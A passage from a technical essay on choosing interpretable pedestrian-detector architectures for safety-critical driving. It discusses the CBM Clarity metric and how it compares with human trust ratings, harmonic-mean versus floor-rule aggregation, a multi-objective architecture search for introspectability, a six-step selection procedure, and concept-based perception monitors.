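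### What the 50 participants judged

Panousis and Marcos also tested whether the metric matches human judgement. They took 100 bird photos and eight models, which gave 800 combinations of photo and active concepts. Each of 50 participants saw 30 of these, with numbers and colours showing how much each concept supported or opposed the model's answer. Participants judged from the concepts whether the model had classified the photo correctly, on a scale from −2 (almost surely wrong) to 2 (almost surely right). A model's "trust" score is its average rating.

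CBM Clarity had the highest correlation with trust (0.975), followed by the geometric mean of the same three components (0.967), precision alone (0.940) and the arithmetic mean (0.912). Accuracy had a correlation of −0.47, which was not significant. Models with a trained predictor averaged 0.79 and models that used CLIP's scores averaged −0.03.

With only eight models, these figures can't show that the harmonic mean is the best way to combine the components. The 95% interval for precision alone runs from about 0.70 to 0.99, which includes the result for CBM Clarity. The models also fall into two groups, with and without concept labels, and any measure that separates the groups will correlate strongly with trust.

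Trust here means only that people believed the model was right. The paper doesn't report how often that belief was correct. This matters more for safety, since participants in the HIVE study tended to believe even wrong predictions once they saw an explanation. A better test would check whether explanations from models with high CBM Clarity help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

### Is a harmonic mean better than a Pareto front?

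Panousis and Marcos argue that a concept bottleneck needs accuracy, sparsity and precision, so strength in one can't make up for failure in another. A model with near-perfect accuracy and sparsity but no correct concepts gives worthless explanations. It can still sit at an attractive point on a Pareto front, but the harmonic mean of its three scores is zero. They add that a front drawn from accuracy and sparsity alone can hide a collapse in precision.

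The argument works well against arithmetic averages, which would give such a model about 0.67, but it is weaker against Pareto fronts. A front that leaves out precision hides a collapse in precision, but so would a harmonic mean that left it out. If the front includes precision, the engineer can see the zero and reject the model. With only a single score of 0.34, the engineer can't tell whether the model is inaccurate, activates too many concepts or activates the wrong ones. The standard CBM and the best Bernoulli model have almost the same CBM Clarity, yet one misclassifies 38% of the birds and the other 23%.

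The harmonic mean also allows one quality to offset another as long as none is close to zero. If the Bernoulli model's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 17% while its sparsity and precision stayed the same, its score would still match that of the ℓ0 model, which is 83.2% accurate. A pedestrian detector with clear concepts could therefore score well despite a miss rate too high for any safety case.

Researchers who build composite indices, such as country rankings, have long debated such offsetting. *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (2019) points out that it occurs with both arithmetic and geometric averages. Scoring each candidate by its weakest component prevents it, and *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) includes this among its 13 methods. By that rule, the standard CBM (0.617) would beat the best Bernoulli model (0.538).

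Panousis and Marcos describe their aim as a "conjunctive validity criterion", meaning that a model that fails on any one quality fails altogether. A separate minimum for each quality would express this more directly. The engineer could then use CBM Clarity to compare the models that pass, or to check quickly for bottlenecks whose concepts are mostly wrong. Even high precision doesn't rule out leakage.

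### Searching for an interpretable architecture

A company can use neural architecture search, in which an algorithm proposes, trains and compares many designs, instead of choosing among existing backbones. When a search has a second goal besides accuracy, that goal is often small size, little computation or low latency, according to *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025). In *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021) made interpretability the second goal.

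They averaged a network's activations in all layers over the images of each class, which gives one long vector Φ per class. Their measure, introspectability, is the average cosine distance between the vectors of two classes c and k:

introspectability = average over all pairs of 1 − cos(Φ_c, Φ_k)

Introspectability measures how well a network separates classes, which is different from representational clarity. A network scores high if pedestrians and cyclists activate different units, even if nobody can tell what those units respond to.

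The search covered 15,625 encodings of small CNNs. A genetic algorithm kept a population of 64 designs, favoured those on the Pareto front, and combined and altered them to produce the next generation. The table compares this method with a search for accuracy alone, on CIFAR-10 (tiny photos in ten classes) and on images from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels.

| Dataset and goal | Best accuracy | Median accuracy | Highest introspectability | Median introspectability |
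|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10, both | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 |
| Small ImageNet, accuracy | 47.8% | 44.9% | 0.301 | 0.053 |
| Small ImageNet, both | 47.3% | 39.1% | 0.317 | 0.104 |

The best accuracy hardly changed, because a search for both goals also keeps the most accurate designs. Median accuracy fell by 9.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 on the small ImageNet images. An engineer needs one design that does well on both measures, and the most accurate design is generally not the most introspectable, so these changes don't exactly measure how much accuracy the engineer would give up. Carmichael and colleagues report a clear trade-off along the front that became stronger as the tasks got harder. More accurate designs had more convolutional layers, and more introspectable ones had more pooling layers, which average neighbouring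 values.

Some designs were highly introspectable but no more accurate than guessing, which is a good reason to set a minimum accuracy. But introspectability was also useful in practice. When the researchers mislabeled 20% of CIFAR-10 images, highly introspectable networks were better at finding the mislabeled ones.

Carmichael and colleagues note that the trade-off they found seems to contradict Rudin's view, but that they compared designs from a single family while she compares different kinds of model. Their experiments are from 2021, use tiny images and include no transformers. The CIFAR-10 networks also trained for only 12 epochs during the search. Repeating the search on street images, with a measure based on named concepts, would be more informative about pedestrian detectors.

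### A selection procedure

For a safety-critical detector, the floor rule seems the best basis for a choice, because under it clarity cannot make up for an unacceptable miss rate. A Pareto front is useful as a first step to remove candidates that have no advantage.

1. Fix the safety concepts and the limits. Before scoring anything, write down the concepts that matter, such as legs, heads and wheelchairs, and the things a network must not confuse them with. Set the highest acceptable miss rate for each important group, such as half-hidden pedestrians or pedestrians at night, along with a limit on latency.

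2. Match the training. All candidates should have the same pretraining data, street images, image resolution and computing budget. If the company can only get finished weights, it can still choose between those networks, but it shouldn't credit the difference to architecture. In their comparison of CNNs with transformers, Hesse and colleagues matched models to within a million parameters and balanced the training methods. Both groups averaged 81% accuracy, and the transformers did better on most other qualities, but the researchers still advise caution because they couldn't control everything.

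3. Repeat the training. Five runs with different random seeds give a 95% margin of error of about 1.24 standard deviations for the average score. The small spread that Panousis and Marcos found is probably too optimistic for a whole detector, since their runs retrained only the layers on top of fixed CLIP features.

4. Use two unrelated measures of clarity. One could be how well concept vectors outline the safety concepts in labelled images, and the other how well people predict where a feature responds. Two scores that both rely on CLIP could share the same errors.

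5. Apply the limits, then compare clarity. Reject every candidate whose upper bound exceeds a limit. If both measures favour the same remaining candidate by more than the margin of error, choose it. Otherwise treat the leading candidates as tied and take the one that misses the fewest pedestrians.

6. Check that the ranking holds. Repeat the comparison with slightly different limits, different scoring images and each safety concept left out in turn. Then test the chosen detector on new encounters, since its lead may be partly luck.

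The fourth step matters because the ranking of architectures can depend on the measure. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny from scratch on the same groups of 80 ImageNet classes. VGG16 produced the most compact Grad-CAM heatmaps, but with CRAFT, a method that extracts concepts from the activations, its explanations were the least faithful on two of the tests. When the researchers changed the images slightly, ConvNeXt-Tiny's explanations were the most stable of the three with Grad-CAM and the least stable with CRAFT. These tests mostly concern explanations of decisions, not the clarity of features, but clarity rankings are fragile too, as when a baseline correction reversed the order of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32.

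### Keeping the most accurate detector

Before giving up accuracy for clarity, the company can try to make the most accurate detector clearer, for example by adding a clarity term such as a sparsity penalty to its training loss. Carmichael and colleagues added an introspectability term for the designs on their Pareto front. On CIFAR-10, median introspectability rose from 0.196 to 0.249, while the best accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 87.7%. However, calculating the term slowed training by several orders of magnitude. A network trained to score well on one measure of clarity also needs testing with another, because its score may have improved without the network becoming clearer.

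Another option is to train many versions of the same design and pick the clearest of those that are almost equally accurate. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents a method for finding many near-optimal ProtoPNets, which would let an engineer choose one with sensible prototypes.

The company can also leave the detector unchanged and add a concept-based monitor, such as the one Schwalbe and colleagues built for body parts. Checking the detector's own confidence isn't enough because, as *TRIM* (2026) points out, a missed object may have no candidate detection, and so no confidence score to check. *TRIM* therefore monitors the internal activations of detectors that work on laser scans.

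A monitor can also raise false alarms, each of which may slow or stop the car. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which tests a monitor based on fuzzy rules, holds that a good monitor makes the system safer without making it less available. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 100 of 10,000 frames, and the monitor catches 60 of these but also raises an alarm in 2% of the other frames. The monitor then raises 198 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms are correct.

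In the invented table, the company could use A as the detector and C as the monitor. Running them one after the other takes 90 ms, which is too slow, but running both at once takes 50 ms if the car has enough computing power. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.12% of the time. But a pedestrian who is hard for one network to detect is often hard for the other, so the engineer has to count how many pedestrians both networks miss in the same test.
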